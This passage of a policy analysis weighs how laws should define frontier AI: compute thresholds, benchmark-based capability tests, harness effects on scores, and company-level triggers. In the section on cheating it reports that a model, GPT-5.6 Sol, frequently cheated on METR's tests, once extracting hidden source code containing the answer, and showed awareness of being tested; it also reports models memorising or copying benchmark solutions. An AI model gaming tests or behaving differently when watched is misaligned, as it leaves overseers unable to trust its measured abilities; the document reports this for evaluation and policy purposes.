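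The model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about how steep the curves are. It explains the order in which developers reach an ability but cannot predict how many months apart they will reach it.

### Does a fixed ability stay equally dangerous?

An ability may be less dangerous if people acquire it later, because society has had time to prepare. The fixed-danger calculation leaves this out. Software companies can use leading models to find and repair security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, so that knowing how to make a pathogen is no longer enough to produce one. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. If defences improve quickly, the threshold could stay the same or even rise.

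If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 is as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP three years earlier. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 keeps the risk constant only if defences have improved so much that society can cope with this stronger model as well as it could have coped with a 10^26 FLOP model in 2023.

The defences also have to be ready before the ability spreads. In the example above, the middle developer catches up in about two years, or in ten months if the yearly gain is sixteenfold. If the leader publishes the parameters, society has no time to prepare.

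The argument seems strongest for cyberattacks, because a software company can send the same patch to millions of machines, although their owners still have to install it. It is much weaker for biology because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model.

These are plausible mechanisms, but neither paper measures how fast defences improve. Researchers could get some evidence by testing the same unchanged model against up-to-date computer systems every year. If its attacks succeeded less often each time, that ability would be getting less dangerous.

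The "upper limit" also holds only if the aim is to regulate a fixed level of ability. Heim and Koessler mention that malicious actors could become more numerous or more willing to use AI. The same ability would then be more dangerous, and a threshold based on risk would have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

### The case for raising it

New dangers will probably appear in the largest models first, and regulators have few people who can examine those models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, warns that an unchanged threshold will cover many more firms as computing gets cheaper, and that the extra work could make approvals slower and less reliable. If more than two hundred models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, a regulator might look briefly at all of them and miss the few that matter. Meanwhile, developers of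 harmless models pay what the Center for Data Innovation calls a compliance tax.

A threshold set as a precaution should also rise as knowledge improves. Regulators cover the models above it because those models *might* be dangerous. When testing shows that a generation of models is safe, regulators have little reason to keep covering it.

Monitoring the leading developers also gives some protection against risks from smaller ones, because the leaders' models show what smaller developers will be able to build later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) argues that responsible work at the frontier may allow others to develop safety practices and defences before an ability spreads. Most of the models that a lower threshold would newly cover have abilities already seen in larger models.

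### The case for lowering it

Raising the threshold to keep pace with the frontier would exempt smaller developers from their duties just as their models gain the abilities that justified imposing those duties on the leaders. Those models are no safer because larger ones exist. There are also more of these developers, and many have less money to spend on security. They may learn of a danger from the leader's test results, but the results wouldn't oblige them to secure their models or report incidents.

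Setting a threshold too high is also a hard mistake to undo. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that verifying the deletion of every copy may be impossible. He is writing about an international ban on training above a threshold, which is far stricter than any law described here, but copies are just as hard to trace under a reporting law. An unnecessary safety report, by contrast, wastes some staff time, and a legislature can drop the requirement the next year.

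Better knowledge doesn't fully justify raising the threshold either, because testing clears only the models that were tested, and later models trained with the same compute will be more capable. If regulators are short of staff, a legislature can hire more or lighten the duties without exempting dangerous models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising a threshold because computing has become cheaper means accepting more risk in return for lower burdens.

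Much of the disagreement is about whether an ability will still be dangerous when smaller developers acquire it. Nobody has good evidence on that, so the decision has to depend more on the wording of each law. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the European threshold, and the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below it. The American state laws are based on a fixed level of harm and include no power to designate models, so raising their threshold alone would leave dangerous models outside the law.

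### Relative, falling and two-tier thresholds

In 2023 the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about half of GPT-4's training compute. A threshold set at half of Grok 4's would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition as covering whichever models are the most advanced at the time, because drafters who meant the leading models of a particular date would have named it. On that reading, the Commission should keep raising the threshold as the frontier advances.

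Another proposal is a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Today that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold. So even a law aimed at the leading models needs a higher threshold only if it is meant to cover few enough of them.

With a relative threshold, one company can change whether other companies' models are covered. If the threshold is half the compute of the largest training run, a new largest run of 10^27 FLOP would raise it to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's model trained with 4 × 10^26 would no longer be covered. Using the third- or fifth-largest run as the reference would make the threshold steadier, and a law could also keep covering any model it already covers. Developers would still have to report their compute, at least confidentially.

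A falling threshold makes most sense for a specific danger that testers have confirmed in a model whose training compute is known, because it can then be based on a finding instead of the drafters' guess. Suppose testers found in 2026 that a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If training efficiency tripled each year, the threshold for that danger would fall to 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028. It would need to be set somewhat lower than these figures, because a smaller model might already have the same ability.

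Each year's threshold should apply only to models trained that year, because older models got less ability from the same compute. Otherwise, a threshold lowered sixteenfold to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP would cover OpenAI's GPT-3, a far weaker model from 2020 that used around 10^23 FLOP.

The threshold would also need frequent review. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends a review at least every year. Between yearly reviews, the threshold could become three times too high at the slowest rate in the table and sixteen times too high at the fastest. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check it every couple of months.

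Falling thresholds work badly for specialised models. The revoked American order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute is a suitable measure for them. Biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many groups could exceed a threshold low enough to matter. The quality of the data also has much more influence on what the tools can do. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, an advanced protein predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the order's threshold.

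A law could combine the two designs. Developers above a relative threshold would test broadly for unknown dangers, protect their models against theft and tell the government what they found. Developers above a lower, falling threshold would test only for dangers already confirmed in larger models, and would report incidents. With the figures used here, the tiers might begin at 2.5 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Two thresholds fit the way dangerous abilities seem to spread, from larger models to smaller ones, better than any single threshold. A developer overtaken by the frontier would also still be covered by the law, but with lighter duties.

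Having two tiers means a second threshold to maintain and argue about, and the lower threshold cannot keep falling forever. If it fell threefold a year, the cost of computing at that threshold would drop from $4.6 million to under $10,000 within six years, even if chips got no cheaper. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The lower threshold therefore needs a floor, below which governments would have to rely on controlling the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

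## Can measured capability replace compute in the definition?

A law that defined frontier AI by capability would not need a new compute threshold each time training became more efficient. It would cover a small model distilled from a large one if the small model could do the same dangerous things, as well as a model that reached the same level by reasoning for a long time before answering. California's legislature considered such a test in SB 1047 but removed it. A capability test is only as reliable as its measurements, and legislators now have far more evidence about those measurements than they did then.

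### The two drafts of SB 1047

As an alternative to the compute threshold, the May 2024 draft covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained above the threshold in 2024. Developers were to judge expected performance by benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models.

Because that clause named a year, its standard stayed at the ability of a 2024 model while the compute needed to reach that ability fell. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have met the standard, and by 2028 about 1.2 × 10^24 would have been enough. The law would have covered these models without anyone having to predict how fast the required compute would fall. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill. The clause guarded against under-inclusion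 because a test joined by "or" can only add models.

Applying the clause would have been hard. It named no benchmark, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised an early draft as requiring similar performance on "commonly used benchmarks", which leaves the choice open. A developer in 2024 would also have had to guess how a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would score, because no such model was public. The first known to exceed that threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation, was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

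MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics instead feared the clause would eventually cover smaller models with similar general ability. The clause was meant to do that, so they were in effect objecting to a fixed standard. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the clause and added the $100 million cost floor that appears in the final version.

The cost floor guarded against including too many models, because an additional requirement can only narrow a definition. If the price of computing fell to half the earlier estimate, $100 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 operations instead of 8 × 10^25, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would fall below the floor and no longer count.

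The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost floor. If the agency had learned of a dangerous model trained from scratch with 10^25 operations for about $12.5 million, lowering the compute threshold by any amount would not have covered the model, because its training cost would still have been below the floor.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark score reflects both the model and the software that runs it, which testers call a harness. The harness passes tasks to the model, returns the model's actions, and controls what information the model retains from one step to the next.

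In September 2026, the harness made a very large difference to how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the benchmark's restricted set of games. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

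| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A law covering models that score at least 50% would cover Astra at every setting with the Provider Adapter, but only at the three highest of the six settings with the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

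OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

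In that case the developer wanted a high score and looked for what was limiting the model's performance. A developer whose legal duties depended on the result would want a low score, and could get one without cheating by running the test with a plain, defensible harness and reporting the result.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the plain harness, because testing every company's model under the same minimal conditions makes the scores comparable. The European definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so comparable scores suit it. The higher score is more useful for a law about mass casualties, since an attacker would use whatever features make the model work best. The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the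 Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

### Whether cheating counts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same test harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

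| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its longest tasks take a person about a day, so a figure of 270 hours extrapolates far past anything in the test. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones needed to settle which figure is right. The choice also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

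METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest software work, but it makes less sense for a law about cyberattacks or models that escape control, because breaking into the test environment is itself a sign of the ability the law is about. If a statute only required "a time horizon above 20 hours", the tester would choose which rule to use, and that choice would decide whether Sol was covered.

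METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend. That is reasonable expert judgment, but a developer could contest it in court much more easily than a count of operations. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

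METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of how well models write software. It consists of 500 problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden checks. When OpenAI created the set, three experts independently reviewed each problem to check its quality.

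In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as checks that required a function name not given in the problem. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test could show only about three more percentage points of genuine improvement.

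Scores were also too high because the problems and their solutions were on the public internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI found that each of the models it probed, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce some solutions or problem details from memory. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible.

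OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A partly automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but if only 66 to 73% of the tasks were sound, at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks had checks so loose that incomplete work could pass. Models may have passed others by remembering or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test after finding models that copied solutions from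 the projects' histories.

These audits weaken the case for a clause like California's. If the May version of SB 1047 had become law, a court asked in January 2026 which coding benchmark was "commonly used" would probably have named SWE-bench Verified. A few months later, it might have named SWE-bench Pro.

Keeping specialist-written test questions secret makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but the questions can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

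### A test that lasted 14 months

Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an early record of 13%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. By January 2026 the record was 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for that model. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

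Part of the jump in scores between January and June may come from the correction, since the later scores are for the repaired set and a model cannot be expected to match a wrong answer key. Even so, scores rose so quickly that if a legislature had written Tier 4 into a bill in the summer of 2025, the test might have become obsolete before the law took effect.

How much saturation matters depends on the definition. If a law covered every model that scored above 50% on a test, the test would still work when models reached 98%, because they would still be above the threshold. The law would cover more and more models, as a fixed standard of danger is meant to. Saturation is a much bigger problem for a relative definition such as the European one, which has to distinguish the most advanced models from those just behind them.

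A harder replacement can fail at the other end of the scale. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, present 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, and require the model to produce a proof that a computer can check. Astra scored 3%, which is two problems. A test on which the strongest model solves two problems says little about the differences between the models below it. (Its design has a feature that a regulator could copy, since every model gets the same $300 for each problem.)

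### Capability is known only after training

Unlike training compute, capability is unknown until the model exists, which is too late to trigger duties such as security during training. *Legal Considerations* concludes that a capability definition makes it hard to regulate development, though it can still work for rules that apply between training and release.

The May draft of SB 1047 based its test on the performance a developer could reasonably expect. Such a test can be applied before the model can be measured, but it depends on the developer's forecast of its own model's performance. It may be better to test saved copies of the model at intervals during training. The developer would then learn within weeks that the model had passed the capability threshold, but the definition would still need another trigger for the first weeks of the run.

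Capability can also change after the last test. Sol's score on the public ARC games tripled in July 2026 because OpenAI changed two settings, without changing the model's parameters. A model could be below the legal threshold at release and above it a month later because somebody found a better way to run it. The amount of compute used in its original training would stay the same.

### Compute first, capability second

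A legislature could adopt Heim's idea of using compute to trigger closer scrutiny by writing a two-stage test into the definition. A developer planning a training run above a fairly low compute threshold would notify the regulator and protect the model against theft. After training, testers would measure the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer would take on the full duties only if those capabilities exceeded a set level; otherwise the model would leave the regime.

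A two-stage law solves the timing problem because the early duties depend only on compute, which the developer already knows. It also makes a low threshold less burdensome. Under California's present law, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would impose the full framework on every large developer above the new threshold. Under a two-stage law, the additional developers would have to give notice, meet security requirements and complete a test, and most might have no further duties.

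The first stage still limits what the second can find. Suppose 60 models exceed the compute threshold, and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. Another five dangerous models are below the threshold. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, they will identify 18 of the 20 and also four harmless models. The law then covers 22 models instead of 60. It misses seven dangerous ones, and five of those were never tested. Perfect tests would reduce the seven only to five. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

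So a legislature with money to spend may gain more by widening the first stage than by perfecting the second. The most useful addition would be a rule requiring tests for any model distilled from a covered model, whatever its own training compute. The first version of New York's law had a clause with a similar aim. The European Union's rules on rebuttal and designation are already close to a two-stage system, with designation based on criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

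The law must also specify a model's status while testing is unfinished or inconclusive. Treating the model as covered until tests show that it falls outside the definition is safer and gives the developer a reason to cooperate. It also reduces the risk of exempting a capable model that scored low because of a poor harness or too little reasoning time. A high score on secret questions is harder to attribute to flaws in the test.

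### Better measuring instruments

Combining many tests reduces the effect of a single bad one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by turning results from a range of benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the index values for September's leading models. Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

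A law with a threshold of 165 would cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable 5.1 on the software index. The general index is a plausible measure for the European definition, which is about general capability. It suits the American state laws much less well, because a model could be average at mathematics and software but unusually good at helping someone grow a pathogen.

Those laws would need tests of the particular dangers they name. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. That body would consult companies, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to these risks, and update it regularly. A government institute can keep its test questions out of training data and can use knowledge about weapons that no company should publish. A classified federal benchmark would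 go furthest in both respects, but a developer could hardly check or challenge its own result.

Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated, just as other tests do. For example, OpenAI claims that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A government institute would need money and staff to keep writing new questions, and if it fell a year behind, it could be using an outdated test harness and testing for the previous year's dangers.

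Whoever runs the tests, the law could cite a numbered version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's handling of FrontierMath is a reasonable example to follow. Its page for the corrected set lists how many problems were changed and removed, and links to the old version. It also specifies the test conditions, including a limit of one million tokens per attempt and the exact versions of the software libraries a model may use. Without such detail, two groups can measure different things under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI notes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI's published results may have differed from its own because OpenAI used a different set of problems, a stronger harness or more compute per answer.

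A statute that cited FrontierMath version 1 would have kept that version's errors in force until the legislature amended the statute. If it instead cited the benchmark "as updated", a private organisation could change which companies had legal duties by editing a web page. Having a public body formally adopt each version would avoid both problems but add some delay.

Who holds the test questions also matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that the company has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, so there is no sign that access helped. A regulator would still do better to withhold all the questions than to check afterwards whether access helped.

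### What a legal capability test would have to specify

Most of these problems become manageable if the law or a regulation settles them in advance.

| What the text must settle | A rule that would work |
|---|---|
| Ability | A named task connected to the harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen |
| Questions | A numbered version that a public body has adopted and keeps secret from developers |
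| Set-up | The model without its safeguards, with the memory features and tools its developer offers customers, and a fixed budget per task |
| Scoring | Results with cheating counted as failure and as success, and a statement of which one decides |
| Uncertainty | The model is cleared only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the line |
| Tester | A government institute, or an outside tester whose conclusions the developer cannot veto |
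| Timing | During training, before release, and again after a substantial change in tools or set-up |
| Corrections | A fresh look at affected models when the test changes, with no penalty for having relied on the old version |

The rule on uncertainty would often decide whether a model is covered. If the threshold were 20 hours, METR's lowest estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours, would fall below it, but the interval around that estimate extends to 40 hours. Sol would remain covered under the rule in the table. If the rule instead required the whole interval to be above the threshold, Sol would not be covered, even if testers left out the cheating attempts.

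Capability measurements are less precise when the test is small. On a 48-question test, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably separate a model at 45% from one at 55%. With 400 questions, the margin is about five points. Writing 400 good questions about a dangerous subject is expensive, so the precision of a legal threshold will depend partly on the budget for writing them.

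A definition based on measured capability still needs a threshold. A benchmark score is a closer proxy for ability than compute is, but it does not by itself show when a model has become dangerous. For biological weapons, researchers could compare novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine, on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. The legislature could then set the threshold at a stated increase in the novices' success rate. Such trials are too slow to repeat for every model, but a few would show which scores on quicker tests correspond to real help.

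## Should the definition cover companies instead of models?

Compute thresholds and capability tests both sort models one at a time. A law could instead pick out the companies that build the most advanced models and regulate how those companies work, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the case for it in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (Ball later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI, according to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on California's law.)

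### The case against sorting models

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but they object that new training methods keep changing how much a model's training compute reveals about it. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. It was much smaller than the full o1 model and almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

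A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but it would first have to decide what counts as training. When compute thresholds were introduced, about 99% of training compute went into pretraining. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20%. The regulator would have to decide whether to count compute used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a developer used a covered model to find a better design, then trained a much smaller model with that design, the regulator would also have to decide whether the smaller model is covered too. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to favour whichever answers kept them below the threshold.

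Testing directly for dangerous abilities has another drawback. If a law applies only after a developer finds such an ability, the developer has a reason not to look. That would be harmful because governments and the public rely heavily on developers' own tests.

Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than its model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its next model, or fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A company-based law can cover such failures. It can also require companies to report any new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, so nobody has to decide whether an update created a "new model".

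### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

Regulating companies has precedents in finance and insurance, where American rules often depend on characteristics of the firm, such as its size. By contrast, regulators treat drugs one product at a time. This works because drugs take years to develop, and the manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it ships. A safe financial product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. An AI model that its developer hosts, updates and monitors is more like the financial product. The comparison is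 weaker for a model whose parameters are public, since anyone can run a copy regardless of what the developer does later.

Michigan legislators have proposed a lower spending test. House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

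### Small developers and spin-offs

A developer with a modest budget may build a dangerous model. A few weeks before the Carnegie paper, Bommasani and colleagues gave DeepSeek as an example of an important developer that company-level thresholds might miss. They added that even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by ordinary measures such as headcount.

A spending test handles the headcount problem but can still miss developers that spend less by following the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, far above the proposed trigger, but that only about $500 million of this went into the final training runs of released models. A competitor that learned which methods worked could skip most of the experiments. If it paid only for the final runs, it would spend half the trigger on computing and might end up with similar models.

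Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They say a company-based law may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They would still want the law for the leading companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first, along with heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their trigger therefore has the same weakness as a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, because both exempt the developers behind it.

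A company could also split itself up to avoid the trigger. One that spends $1.6 billion a year could move half its research into a second company, leaving each with $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as common-control tests in banking, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few leading developers. But their sample wording doesn't add together the spending of related companies. A legislature should add that requirement, as California did for revenue.

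Such a rule would not reach researchers who leave to start an independent company. They take their knowledge with them, and their company has no spending record. The law would cover the new company in its first year only if it planned to spend more than $1 billion.

### Spending and revenue as proxies

Spending may be a less direct indicator of danger than compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to company-level ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that legislators can follow companies and budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

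A test based on all research spending avoids one accounting problem because it includes failed work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only the run that produced the final model, and not discarded branches, would let developers omit substantial portions of their work. But a spending test leaves it unclear which research counts. The sample wording depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, and a company could describe a project to improve its search engine as either general AI research or ordinary product development.

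Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company spends enough on AI research to be covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that if companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't. A spending trigger therefore needs audited accounts that separate AI research from other spending.

Revenue is easier to verify, but a test based on it alone can cover large firms with harmless products, such as a bank that earns $40 billion a year and spends $50 million trying out AI. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company measures partly for this reason. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI would exempt the bank, but not a company that spent $1 billion on a general model and got a poor one. How much it matters that such a company is covered depends on the duties imposed, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave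 open. Publishing a few reports about a harmless model would add little to the cost of a billion-dollar programme, while inspections like those at nuclear plants, the strictest option they mention, would add a great deal.

The table applies three tests to invented developers. California's full duties require both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million.

| Developer | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue above $500 million | Research above $1 billion | California's full duties |
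|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $20 billion | $10 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Maker of many smaller models | $5 billion | $2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| New company with rich investors | $200 million | $1.2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Low-cost follower | $50 million | $60 million | 5 × 10^24 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
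| Bank trying out AI | $40 billion | $50 million | 10^23 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

All three tests exempt the follower, whatever its model can do. The research test does best on the other four, but only because the example assumes that everyone reports research spending honestly.

### A capable developer with $200 million in revenue

New York and Illinois, like California, combine a compute test with a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar combination, with spending in place of revenue, and call such designs a possible intermediate step. Requiring both tests keeps the bank in the table outside the definition, but it also exempts a developer that falls short on either one.

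Suppose the new company in the table earned $200 million in 2026 and releases its model in March 2027. At the chip price used earlier, 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $250 million, which the company pays with investors' money. Under California law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains which duties depend on that difference.

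| Rule in California | The new company | The same company with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes | Yes, including risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
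| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failures to publish or report | No | Yes |

The last row weakens the first two. The company must report a serious incident, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. Employees who suffer retaliation can still sue.

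If the company's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, nine months after the release, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that sold nothing could remain exempt indefinitely. It might keep its best model in-house, to trade on financial markets or to design the next model, and never have to send the state a summary of the risks of internal use. That duty fits such a company best, but it applies only to companies above the revenue threshold.

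Lighter duties for small companies generally make sense. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers in which smaller developers report some information without carrying out every evaluation. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford when investors pay for the work. A company with a $1.2 billion research budget can afford to write a safety framework, whatever its revenue.

California could fix this by applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in either revenue or yearly AI research spending. The new company would then qualify, but a university group that trained a very large model on donated computers probably would not. New York's original spending test would also have covered the company.

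### When a company trigger goes out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need changing much less often than a model trigger, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the law aims to cover the leading developers. A regulator could check the trigger by comparing the companies above it with those whose systems independent testers place near the frontier. To decide which systems are near the frontier, it could use the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

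A company that appears only on the testers' list is evidence that the trigger is too high. If several companies pass the trigger with systems that are years behind, the trigger is too low. A regulator could compare the lists every year, when companies publish their accounts, without anyone having to estimate training compute. It could leave the trigger unchanged as long as the lists still matched.

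A spending trigger goes out of date much faster if the law aims to cover a fixed level of danger. Suppose developing some dangerous ability costs $1 billion in 2026, mostly for computing. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and each operation gets 25% cheaper, the cost falls fourfold a year, to $250 million in 2027 and about $63 million in 2028. A compute threshold for the same ability would have to fall only threefold a year, since it doesn't depend on chip prices. So the claim that company triggers last longer is true only if the law aims to cover leading developers rather than a fixed level of danger.

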